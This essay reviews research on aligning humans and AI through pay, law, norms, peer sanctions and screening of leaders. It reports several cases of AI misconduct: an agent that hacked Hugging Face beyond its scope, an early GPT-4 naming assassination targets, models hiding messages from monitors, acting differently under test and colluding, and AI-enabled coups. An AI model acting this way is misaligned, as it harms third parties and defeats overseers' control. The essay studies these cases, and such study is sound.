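Suppose honest work pays a wage of 50, a successful theft yields 200, and a failed theft brings a penalty of 300. If half of all thefts fail, stealing is worth 100 − 150 = −50 on average, which is less than the wage. If a cleverer thief fails only one time in twenty, stealing is worth 190 − 15 = 175, more than three times the wage. An agent that never fails would stay honest only for a wage above 200, more than it could steal. Raising the penalty would not deter this agent, because it would never have to pay it.

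Companies could pass the same threshold. Robin Hanson's *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* quotes Christiano on an automated organisation that learns to maximise its profits and becomes better than human organisations at making goods, influencing governments and extorting rivals. Its shareholders may be able to keep the value it creates as long as they control its computers and its reward and such organisations remain weak enough to govern.

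A large gap in ability may also leave the weaker side unable to say what it wants to forbid. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines ants being able to align humans with their interests. Humans have options that ants couldn't have imagined and that fit ant concepts awkwardly at best, and none of the arrangements Conitzer considers seems completely satisfactory for the ants. Human employers rarely face so large a gap, although a patient trying to instruct a surgeon has a mild version of the problem.

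Some people think pay and law could still work despite such a gap. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that an agent might do what someone wants because it shares that person's values or because it gains from a deal. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips could work for a wage and spend it on paperclips. Seizing power is risky, and a plot that needs many allies is likely to leak. AI systems that expect newer models to overtake them would also have a selfish reason to protect the property of the weak.

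This writer expects p in the inequality to stay high because other AI systems would help enforce the law. The writer adds that the argument is stronger if no small group of agents can take over the world. Otherwise it looks weak, since the enforcers might belong to that group.

### Enhanced humans as a test

Cognitively enhanced people would have human motives and superhuman ability, so considering them helps show whether motives or ability sets the two problems apart. Some researchers want to create such people, partly because they hope smarter people could solve AI alignment. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) defends human intelligence amplification against the worry that it would produce more people able to build dangerous AI.

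*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an optimistic piece from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction from AI, argues that making people smarter poses only a weak "human alignment problem", of the kind any group has with incentives and delegation. It considers this problem tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic and gain intelligence slowly. They would only need to become smart enough to work out how to build an aligned AI, not vast superintelligences.

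*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* adds that people can observe their own thinking and guide how their values change, whereas developers can see little of what happens inside an AI. The way human brains learn has also produced many kind people. But the post concedes that unkind people exist, that ordinary people's values tend to be unstable when they gain power, and that any such plan would require trusting the people selected.

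*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), by Beren Millidge, takes the opposite view. Millidge considers repeated rounds of embryo selection that might in theory raise average IQs to 300 or more. He sees no reason to assume that the resulting people would have special access to human values that an AI lacks. The only safety advantage he finds is that such people would probably not arrive until late this century.

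RogerDearnaley thinks friendship and family ties might hold enhanced and unenhanced people together for a decade or two, but he expects the enhanced group to out-compete everyone else after a generation or so. Enhanced people would also have full human rights, so nobody could confine them for testing as a developer can confine an AI. Human alignment researchers therefore can't ethically use some of the best tools for AI alignment, and few people would want to change that.

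The two camps disagree mainly about character. Neither expects a salary and the police to restrain someone with an IQ of 300. The optimists propose to start with kind people and keep the gap in ability small, so they accept much of the argument from power but add that motives matter too. History offers little evidence about how a kind person would behave with such power, because most people never have enough power to show what they would do with it, and dictators had to satisfy their supporters to survive.

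### Whether solving one problem solves the other

Suppose a hospital chain puts an AI system in charge of its waiting list. The system might not do what the managers intend, and their intentions might not be good.

| | Managers want to treat patients sooner | Managers want to shed costly patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what they intend | Waiting times fall, though other hospitals may suffer | Costly patients never get an appointment |
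| AI does something else | The list shrinks because the AI deletes names | The scheme fails, or causes harm that nobody ordered |

Korinek and Balwit provide terms for the top row. An AI has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Direct alignment can fail if the operator identifies the wrong goal, if the operator doesn't convey the goal correctly to the system, or if the system doesn't turn it into the right actions.

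Good intentions don't prevent such failures. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes race from the data because he wants fair results. The program still infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and reproduces the bias in past hiring. Großmann mentions a real case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Better character in the people who set the task would not have fixed the reasoning of one agent, which recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

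Well-intentioned people can choose to wait, which careless or greedy people are less likely to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. If every developer agreed to that and kept the agreement, aligning people would remove most of the danger without aligning any AI. The pause would also postpone the benefits of AI and leave the technical problem unsolved.

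Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, use the term "bad principal problem" for aligned AI in the hands of people with bad aims. Aligning a system to its developer helps against malicious customers, because the system will refuse requests that the developer wants refused, but it does nothing to stop the developer from misusing the system. Guest and colleagues propose remedies aimed at people: denying malicious actors large computing clusters, limiting the open release of the most powerful models, punishing misuse, and repairing the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

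An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows why it matters whose wishes a system follows. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible to users, but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named targets. In one sense, this version was better aligned with its user than the one OpenAI released.

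The philosopher Inchul Yum has argued that alignment may do more harm than good, because it makes powerful systems easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, replying to Yum, shares many of his concerns, while Guest and colleagues think alignment work would remain highly beneficial with the right precautions. Yum's conclusion is less convincing because misaligned systems can also be useful to criminals. Such a system can follow a criminal's orders most of the time and still be dangerous to everyone, including the criminal.

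Several writers worry about what ordinary people will ask AI for. David Althaus uses "human misalignment" to mean bad human values, though he admits the name may be confusing, and he lists Matthew Barnett's "AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement" among the related arguments. Barnett predicts that people will use aligned AI mainly to increase their own consumption. He cites 2019 figures showing that a typical American household spent only 3.1 per cent of its budget on gifts and charity. He argues that aligned AI would act like a huge increase in wealth, and that earlier increases haven't made people selfless.

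Barnett doesn't think selfishness is always bad, since a world of rich people spending money on themselves might be happy. He worries about those with no say in the spending. Many people dislike animal suffering but still eat meat, because giving it up is a sacrifice. If AI systems turned out to be capable of suffering, and suffering made them more productive, their owners would face a similar choice.

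One critic replied that selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, so very rich people would eventually spend most of their resources on moral aims. Another commenter thought that a powerful, obedient AI would make kindness almost free, so its owner would need to be only slightly more helpful than harmful. Barnett answered that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Neither side can settle this with household budgets, because no household has ever been that rich. Barnett's meat example shows that even a small cost can stop people from acting on a sincere preference.

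The writers also disagree about the worst users. Althaus fears that people who enjoy their enemies' suffering could use future technology to inflict it on an enormous scale. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* offers a more hopeful view of what even a bad ruler would choose once he was wiser and his basic needs were met ("CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want on full reflection). The post acknowledges that power and evil tendencies are somewhat correlated. Its conclusion also depends on the ruler reflecting before he acts, which direct alignment doesn't require.

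Harm can also come from the top left of the table, where the AI is obedient and nobody means any harm. Korinek and Balwit's second example is Mark, whose social network uses a program to keep people engaged. The program succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark carries on after he finds out. He doesn't intend the division, which is an externality, a harm to people who had no part in his decision. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that giving everyone an AI aligned with its user would amplify each person's agency without making society healthier, and might speed society's destruction. *Reverse alignment* reports a similar concern from the economist Glen Weyl and others, that aligned AI combined with bad institutions would probably make things worse.

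Partial success in making an AI system safe can be worse than none. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose that releasing a system earns the developer 10 and benefits no one else, and that an accident would cost society 100, of which the developer would bear 20. The developer gains from a release whenever the chance of an accident is below 50 per cent, but society as a whole gains only when it is below 10 per cent. If researchers cut the risk from 60 to 40 per cent, the developer releases the system for an expected profit of 10 − 8 = 2, and society goes from no loss to an expected loss of 40 − 10 = 30.

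The valley would close if a law made the developer pay the full 100, even without technical progress, or if technical progress brought the risk below 10 per cent. Each kind of work can therefore make up for gaps in the other, but in the valley a technical advance does harm unless someone also changes the developer's incentives.

Social alignment still requires separate work on people. A socially aligned AI would refuse to carry out the hospital managers' scheme, but someone has to decide what counts as society's goals and persuade developers to build them in, even when customers would pay more for an AI that obeys them. Korinek and Balwit therefore call for governance that enforces existing norms on developers and operators and creates new norms for AI systems themselves.

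### Whether AI alignment has a solution

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann challenges the idea that either problem could end with a solution, claiming that alignment has no clear definition, that no one can guarantee it even where it is clearly defined, and that guaranteeing it for each system wouldn't make society safe.

The first claim is that alignment has no fixed target, because people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may help change them. Judging alignment by results doesn't help, because the results may take decades to appear. Großmann imagines an AI in 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its makers would have been delighted. But if transformers later did great harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to call the AI misaligned from the start.

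Großmann draws on computer science to support the second claim. Checking whether a system meets an alignment standard for every possible input is undecidable for sufficiently general designs, so no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Monitoring a system in use has similar limits, and training relies on proxies. Großmann also argues that rare failures add up. If people used a system 100 million times a day and one use in a million went wrong, it would fail about 100 times a day.

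The third claim is the most relevant to human alignment. Großmann cites an experiment with agents built on models trained to follow the written constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Groups of these agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this experiment nor similar ones showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A simpler example involves no misaligned agents. Writing hundreds of comments or legal filings takes time, and public bodies rely on that obstacle, but obedient AI systems can remove it for everyone at once.

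Großmann considers several replies. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce numerical guarantees, but those guarantees would be only as good as the model and the specification. Others would replace the search for correct values with a fair process for choosing principles, but people would still have to agree on what is fair.

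The best reply is that perfect guarantees are out of reach but people don't need them. The theorems concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that they don't rule out success on narrower tasks. People would tolerate a hundred failures a day if these were badly worded emails, but not if they were attacks on power stations. Großmann answers that failures can spread from one system to another and that nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance. That is a good argument for continued monitoring, but it doesn't show that making failures rarer and less severe is futile.

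No method of aligning people would meet the same standard. No examination can prove that a surgeon will never harm a patient, and a hospital full of conscientious surgeons can still have a long waiting list. Hospitals rely on training, supervision, records and the power to dismiss staff, and they keep revising all four. For AI, Großmann similarly recommends continued monitoring, clear human responsibility and institutions that can adapt when something goes wrong.

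## Norms, codes of conduct and peer sanctions

A hospital's managers can dismiss a surgeon who doesn't wash, but they are rarely in the room. A nurse who is there can stare at the surgeon's unwashed hands. Norms are among the cheapest ways to align people because colleagues enforce them without being paid to, and they cover conduct that no contract mentions. But they often fail, and sometimes they push people in the wrong direction.

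### How a group decides what to punish

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, has developed a detailed account of how norms work. In a 2025 ICML talk, *Alignment is social*, she said the basic alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. In her view, societies solve this problem by sorting acts into acceptable and unacceptable and getting people to behave accordingly, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

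Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explain the theory in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, building on a model by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In the model, a "classification institution", which may be a court or just talk around a campfire, gives the group one shared answer on whether an act is wrong. Third parties, people whom the act didn't harm, then punish whatever the institution classifies as wrong. A homeowner who refuses to pay a roofer who cheated is retaliating, whereas neighbours who lost nothing but stop hiring the roofer are engaging in third-party punishment. Mockery and criticism also count as punishment.

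Hadfield and Weingast ask why people punish violations of norms, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. They focus on punishment because even selfish people will comply once it is reliable. Punishing others is inconvenient and can be dangerous, and the essay leaves open why people do it. It mentions three possible explanations: people may be born with a taste for punishing, they may fear being punished themselves if they let offenders off, or they may want to show that the group's rules still have support.

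Punishers also have to agree on whom to punish. A small band can settle this by talking, but a larger, more varied society runs into gaps in its rules and disputes about them, and needs an identifiable body to resolve them. Hadfield and Weingast argue that people will coordinate on such a body only if its rulings are stable, general, clear, neutral and impersonal. In their model, these qualities, which legal philosophers have long admired as the rule of law, keep punishment coordinated. They also let a group change its rules without order breaking down, as when legislators made seat belts compulsory and most drivers began wearing them.

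### Why pointless rules can be useful

Groups also enforce rules that seem to protect nobody, such as dress codes. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*. Obeying a silly rule brings no material benefit to other people, unlike obeying an important rule such as a speed limit. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

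Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They smoke even the feathers and use only dark ones. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly would break the same rules.

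Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why silly rules might help. Each member of a group decides whether to stay or leave, and some members punish rule-breakers. In each encounter, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gains R if the bystander is a punisher and loses R otherwise. Ignoring other losses, staying is therefore worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it as α/(α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers they have met, each added to a starting value that reflects prior beliefs. Silly rules add encounters in which the victim has nothing at stake but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

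Suppose 70 per cent of a group are punishers, but a false rumour has led one member to estimate their share at 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. If every rule is important, her next encounter can raise the estimate to 3/6 at most, and she expects to lose by taking part. If nine rules in ten are silly, she will have about ten encounters for each one that involves an important rule. Seven punishers among those ten would raise her estimate to 9/15, or 60 per cent, and she would stay. If the rumour were true and only three of the ten were punishers, her estimate would fall to 5/15 and she would leave, having lost little.

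Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100. When silly rules were little burden, groups with many of them kept more members after a false alarm about enforcement, and broke up faster when enforcement really had decayed. But punishers lose a small amount in every encounter by showing that they are punishers, and in a group where nine rules in ten are silly, they lose it ten times as often as in a group with none. When that loss was 0.02, against a stake of 1 in each important encounter, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to software agents that learn by trial and error.

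The model assumes that a punisher punishes every violation, but real people punish selectively. A conference might reject every paper that exceeds its page limit but never enforce its ethics code, so authors who inferred from the page limit that the ethics code was also enforced would be wrong.

### Punishment in the laboratory

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people will pay to punish when they gain nothing by it. They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the giver a net 0.6. If everyone gave everything, each would finish the round with 32. If one student kept all 20 while the others gave everything, that student would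 finish with 44 and the others with 24.

In half the rounds, students saw what the others had given and could buy penalty points against them. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost 1 token, and ten cost 30. If the three contributors each spent 1 token on the free rider, the free rider's earnings would fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. A purely selfish student would never buy a point, so standard economic theory predicted no punishment and no contributions.

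Fehr and Gächter kept some groups together for ten rounds and reshuffled others after every round, with everyone anonymous.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The order of the two conditions made little difference. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Students punished the lowest contributors most heavily. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and so lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Sigmund (2007) points out that punishers in the reshuffled groups knew that if a free rider later gave more, somebody else would benefit.

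Punishment raised contributions in the reshuffled groups, but only the fixed groups, whose members had a shared history, settled on a common standard. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of students in fixed groups gave all 20 tokens, while contributions in the reshuffled groups were scattered across the whole range.

Punishment can also fall on people who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using fixed groups and letting students spend one token to remove three from another player. Students in every city punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. This "antisocial punishment" was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. With punishment available,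 the cities' average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of the endowment.

Revenge explains part of this, since students who had received penalties in one round tended to spend more on punishing cooperators in the next. Free riders also responded less to punishment in cities with more antisocial punishment (the correlation was −0.87), perhaps because giving more didn't protect them from being punished. Antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak, but a comparison of 16 groups of students can't establish which caused which.

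Hadfield's theory would predict this, because the power to punish helps a group only if its members broadly agree on who deserves punishment. Peer sanctions can also make a company less safe, for example when staff shun a colleague for raising a safety problem.

### Rules that communities make for themselves

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. In 1990 she proposed eight design principles for institutions that last. A fishing village that met all eight would know who may fish and where the fishing ground ends. Its rules would suit local conditions, and those who did more of the upkeep would get more of the catch. The fishers would help write the rules, and the people monitoring compliance would answer to them. Penalties would start small and increase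 with repeated offences. The village would have an inexpensive way to settle disputes, the government would let it run its own affairs, and it would belong to a larger body that managed the whole coast.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had tested these principles, explicitly or implicitly, and found them well supported. They also split three of the eight principles in two, according to the Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*. For example, one principle now covers who may use the resource, and another covers the boundaries of the resource itself. Field studies like these can't rule out that cohesive communities find it easier both to adopt good rules and to look after their forests. But 91 studies provide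 much broader evidence than a few rounds of a token game, and both kinds of evidence support monitoring and sanctions by the people involved.

### Do professional codes work?

A profession's code of conduct classifies acts in writing, and its effect depends on how readers use it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional society for computing, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short workplace dilemmas, and told some participants to consider the ACM code. Those participants' decisions did not differ measurably from the others'.

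The study tested the simplest way a code could work, in which people read it and then choose better, and found no sign that this happened. The code could still be useful, since the dilemmas were hypothetical, the study could have missed a small effect, and some developers may already have known what the code would recommend. Like most working developers, participants faced no penalty for ignoring the code.

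After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, the US chemical makers' trade association required its members to adopt environmental and safety codes called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly.

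King and Lenox blame the lack of explicit sanctions. A company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and keep polluting, with little risk that the association would expose or expel it. Such a scheme may attract the companies that most need a better reputation. Their findings cover the programme's early years, when no outsiders checked whether members followed the codes.

US nuclear operators built a stronger system in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, including some on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade every plant. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade.

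Besides embarrassment, plant owners faced pressure from the industry's insurer, which took INPO's grades into account when setting premiums, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could shut down a plant whose owner ignored the warnings. The operators also had a strong reason to care about one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. And because most of them were regional monopolies, they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants.

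### Peer pressure among AI researchers

Some of these conditions hold in AI. There are few frontier developers, so each can monitor the others. A disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them, and they know this at least as well as the nuclear operators did.

But AI companies compete directly and guard their methods. No standing body sends engineers from one developer to inspect another's safeguards and reads out the grades to their chief executives. Researchers need no licence, so expulsion from a professional society can't stop them from working, and a researcher who loses the respect of colleagues at one company may find a job at another. Fishers who overfish ruin their own living, so they have a reason to watch each other, but most of the people a dangerous AI system would hurt have no part in monitoring its makers. This last difference makes me doubt that peer pressure could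 restrain AI developers without law behind it.

Research conferences have some power over academics because they can reject papers. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) state that their work follows the code of ethics of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They also disclose how they used AI in writing the paper and its code, as the conference's guidelines require. But authors write these statements about their own work, and conferences have no such power over a company that keeps its most important research secret.

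The deeper obstacle to peer sanctions is that AI researchers disagree about whether it is wrong to train a more powerful model. They do agree that faking results is wrong, and a researcher caught doing it can expect to lose their career. Until they reach similar agreement about training more powerful models, colleagues who try to punish that work will look partisan, and some of the people they criticise will retaliate.

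There seems to be little work from 2025 and 2026 on the professional norms of AI developers. The *Technology & Democracy* programme at Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation aims to foster professional norms that lead to technology supportive of "human pluralism", alongside policy work and training. More of the recent research on norms is about machines. MINT Lab's *lab overview* allots 70 per cent of the group's 2026–2028 programme to the "normative competence" of AI, 20 per cent to governing AI agents and 10 per cent to philosophy for a world after human-level AI.

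### Teaching norms to machines

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines Hadfield's term "normative competence" as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. An AI agent needs this ability because, as with incomplete contracts, nobody can write down every rule in advance. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician urges the retailer to drop one of them. The right response may depend on whether the supplier is accused of unfair labour practices or merely opposed the politician's re-election. The retailer's instructions about price and quality don't cover either case.

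The essay also argues that AI agents should help punish wrongdoers, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts court orders. Companies stay honest today in large part because other people might stop dealing with them if they didn't. If AI agents replace those people and buy from anyone with a low price, human wrongdoers will have less to fear. On this argument, badly designed AI could make people less aligned even if it never broke a rule itself.

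An agent that learned only to avoid sanctions would also learn bad norms, such as giving little in a group that punishes generosity. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell respond with Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, regardless of who is actually blamed. That is a better standard, but using it requires deciding what is fair, a difficulty the theory of punishment was meant to avoid.

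Hadfield's group has tested normative competence. Wynn and colleagues had a small language model join two other AI agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The two agents followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with the made-up word "brimble". They replied only "No response" unless the newcomer followed the rule too, in which case they shared their reasoning and its answers improved.

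Newcomers given only a memory of earlier discussions largely failed to follow the rule, even when a leading model played the newcomer. They did better when also given a "normative module", a component that edits their messages to fit the group's norms. *Normative Modules* (2024) had proposed a component of this kind for learning which behaviour a group's authoritative institution classifies as punishable.

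Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The modules that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks. In one case the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the module treated that symbol, a second one and the words "side" and "velmish" as required in every response. The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and made some quirks use up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. A competent newcomer would have dropped the sonnet, but accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, by more than half for the strongest model tested.

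Young children also copy pointless actions, but they copy less when doing so has a downside for them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI agents, because a child can ask what she did wrong, while the reply "No response." gives an agent little to learn from. All the tests also used a single newcomer and one set of exam questions. Even so, they distinguish reproducing a community's habits from learning which of those habits the community cares about, and the AI agents could do the first without the second.

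### Norms without calculation

Hadfield and Weingast model people who follow norms as rational agents who weigh the chance of punishment. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind disagree. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2026), they compare the mind to a language model that has absorbed its culture and acts by completing patterns. On this view, people act by answering, in effect, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

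Sanctions still matter in this theory. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. The 2026 paper distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and reason about (such as laws), from implicit norms, which they follow without thinking (such as how close to stand to a stranger). This distinction helps explain why people defend norms they struggle to justify. It also suggests one reason the ACM code might have had so little effect, since an explicit rule that someone reads once may never become a habit.

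Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives work, but they argue that their theory explains the same facts as rational choice with fewer assumptions, because it doesn't need to assume that people have fixed preferences. The disagreement matters more for AI, because a language model already completes patterns but may have no stable interests for a sanction to threaten. However, the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiment also completed patterns, and they copied far too many. A theory of appropriateness still has to explain how an agent that completes patterns learns which ones other people enforce.

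### Institutions for AI agents

Other researchers would rather change the surroundings of AI agents than their understanding. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may develop goals its makers didn't intend, and agents that behave well alone may collude in a group. For example, agents that set prices for rival companies might learn to keep them high without being told to. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, what an agent loses by each action and how the system records evidence. Monitors apply rewards and penalties while the agents work, so that obeying the rules becomes each agent's best option.

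This is Hadfield's scheme in software, with a published classification and designated enforcers. It depends on similar conditions, namely that the penalties matter to the agents and the monitors catch enough violations. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text and behave differently when they detect a test. Agents that can do both could collude against the monitors as well as the customers.

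In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes putting the institution inside a single AI system. Its parts would compete for computing resources, and a part that damaged the others' work would lose its share, much as property rights make theft a worse option than trade. People would still choose the parts, set the rules of competition and watch the results. Chai admits that no institution removes self-interest, and aims only to penalize misalignment and make it detectable and correctable. But because the parts would compete on measured performance, one that looked useful while doing harm could still prosper, as the insurance clerks did when they overpaid claims to avoid complaints.

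*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that researchers have already put Ostrom's principles into formal logic and implemented them in software. Software institutions can also make violations impossible, which human institutions rarely can. The paper calls this "regimentation" and distinguishes it from enforcement, which means detecting and punishing violations. A hospital can only discourage a surgeon from skipping handwashing, but a building's control system can block an AI agent's command to shut off the ventilation. It can block only the command, so if a fan breaks, the air will still go stale even though every agent has obeyed the rules.

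## Selecting and educating the people who hold power

Peer pressure works on people who care what their colleagues think. A head of government or a founder with a loyal staff can often ignore colleagues, so their own aims matter more. Developers try to train good values into AI systems, but nobody can do the same to a president. Voters can choose a different president, and teachers and campaigners try to change what people want.

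### Screening candidates for dangerous traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue for keeping cruel and manipulative people out of powerful positions. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to deceive and manipulate others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits overlap, and mild forms are common. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people who have at least some of the traits to a very high degree, such as someone who kills old friends to consolidate power, rather than someone who enjoys a rival's embarrassment.

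Malevolent people often rise to power, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians tend to be obsessed with getting it. Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They expect that malevolent leaders would make war more likely, and that malevolent people running an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs. In their worst case, obedient AI and a technical means of living forever allow a dictator to stay in power permanently.

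They admit the evidence linking personality to these outcomes is fairly weak. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. But they think individuals matter, at least in autocracies. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the system that Stalin had shaped and used his power very differently.

Their main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that candidates can't easily cheat. Most current tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. Psychologists have also learned much of what they know about psychopaths from prisoners, rather than from psychopaths who avoided getting caught. One widely used checklist counts impulsiveness as well as cruelty, yet a cruel person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one. Former colleagues could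 provide better information, unless the candidate has charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, but they would need much more research, including on dangerous people who had never been diagnosed.

AI developers face a similar problem, since a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. But they can test the same model in thousands of situations, which nobody can do with a candidate for prime minister.

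### What a fairly accurate test would achieve

Suppose 10,000 people apply for powerful jobs and 1 per cent of them are dangerous. A test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous applicants and clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged applicants, or about 8 per cent, are dangerous. The test is right nine times out of ten for each group, but the harmless group is so large that false alarms far outnumber correct warnings. If 5 per cent of applicants were dangerous, about 32 per cent of those flagged would be. The 5 per cent rate may be closer to the truth for top jobs, because Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders.

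A result like this would be a terrible basis for accusing anyone. It could still help an employer with plenty of good applicants, because only 10 of the 8,920 people cleared are dangerous, or about one in 900 instead of one in 100. But the employer would also turn away 990 people who did nothing wrong.

Cheating would remove most of that benefit. If dangerous applicants learned to fool the test half the time, it would catch 50 of them and clear the other 50, who would tend to be the best liars. The share of dangerous people on the shortlist would then fall only from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

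Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could also abuse such tests by falsely branding opponents as psychopaths. A government wouldn't need to falsify the results, because a test run honestly would still flag 990 harmless people, and the government could publicise only its critics' results. Althaus and Baumann also take seriously the complaint that testing people for traits they can't change is unfair discrimination.

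Their answer is to confine screening to the most influential jobs. Candidates for a top-secret security clearance already accept interviews with their neighbours and former spouses, and sometimes a lie-detector test, which would be outrageous for a routine job. A good test could be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments used it. But companies may not want one, because a ruthless negotiator can make them money and many people overestimate their ability to spot a bad character. Screening job applicants would also miss founders who already control their companies.

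In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good openings there than on its top priorities. Althaus and Baumann themselves suspect that people have already found many of the best political remedies, such as democracy and the separation of powers. Those remedies limit the damage a bad leader can do, even one whom screening tests would miss.

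### Making it harder to seize power

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. Would-be tyrants have long needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. The report describes how AI might remove that obstacle.

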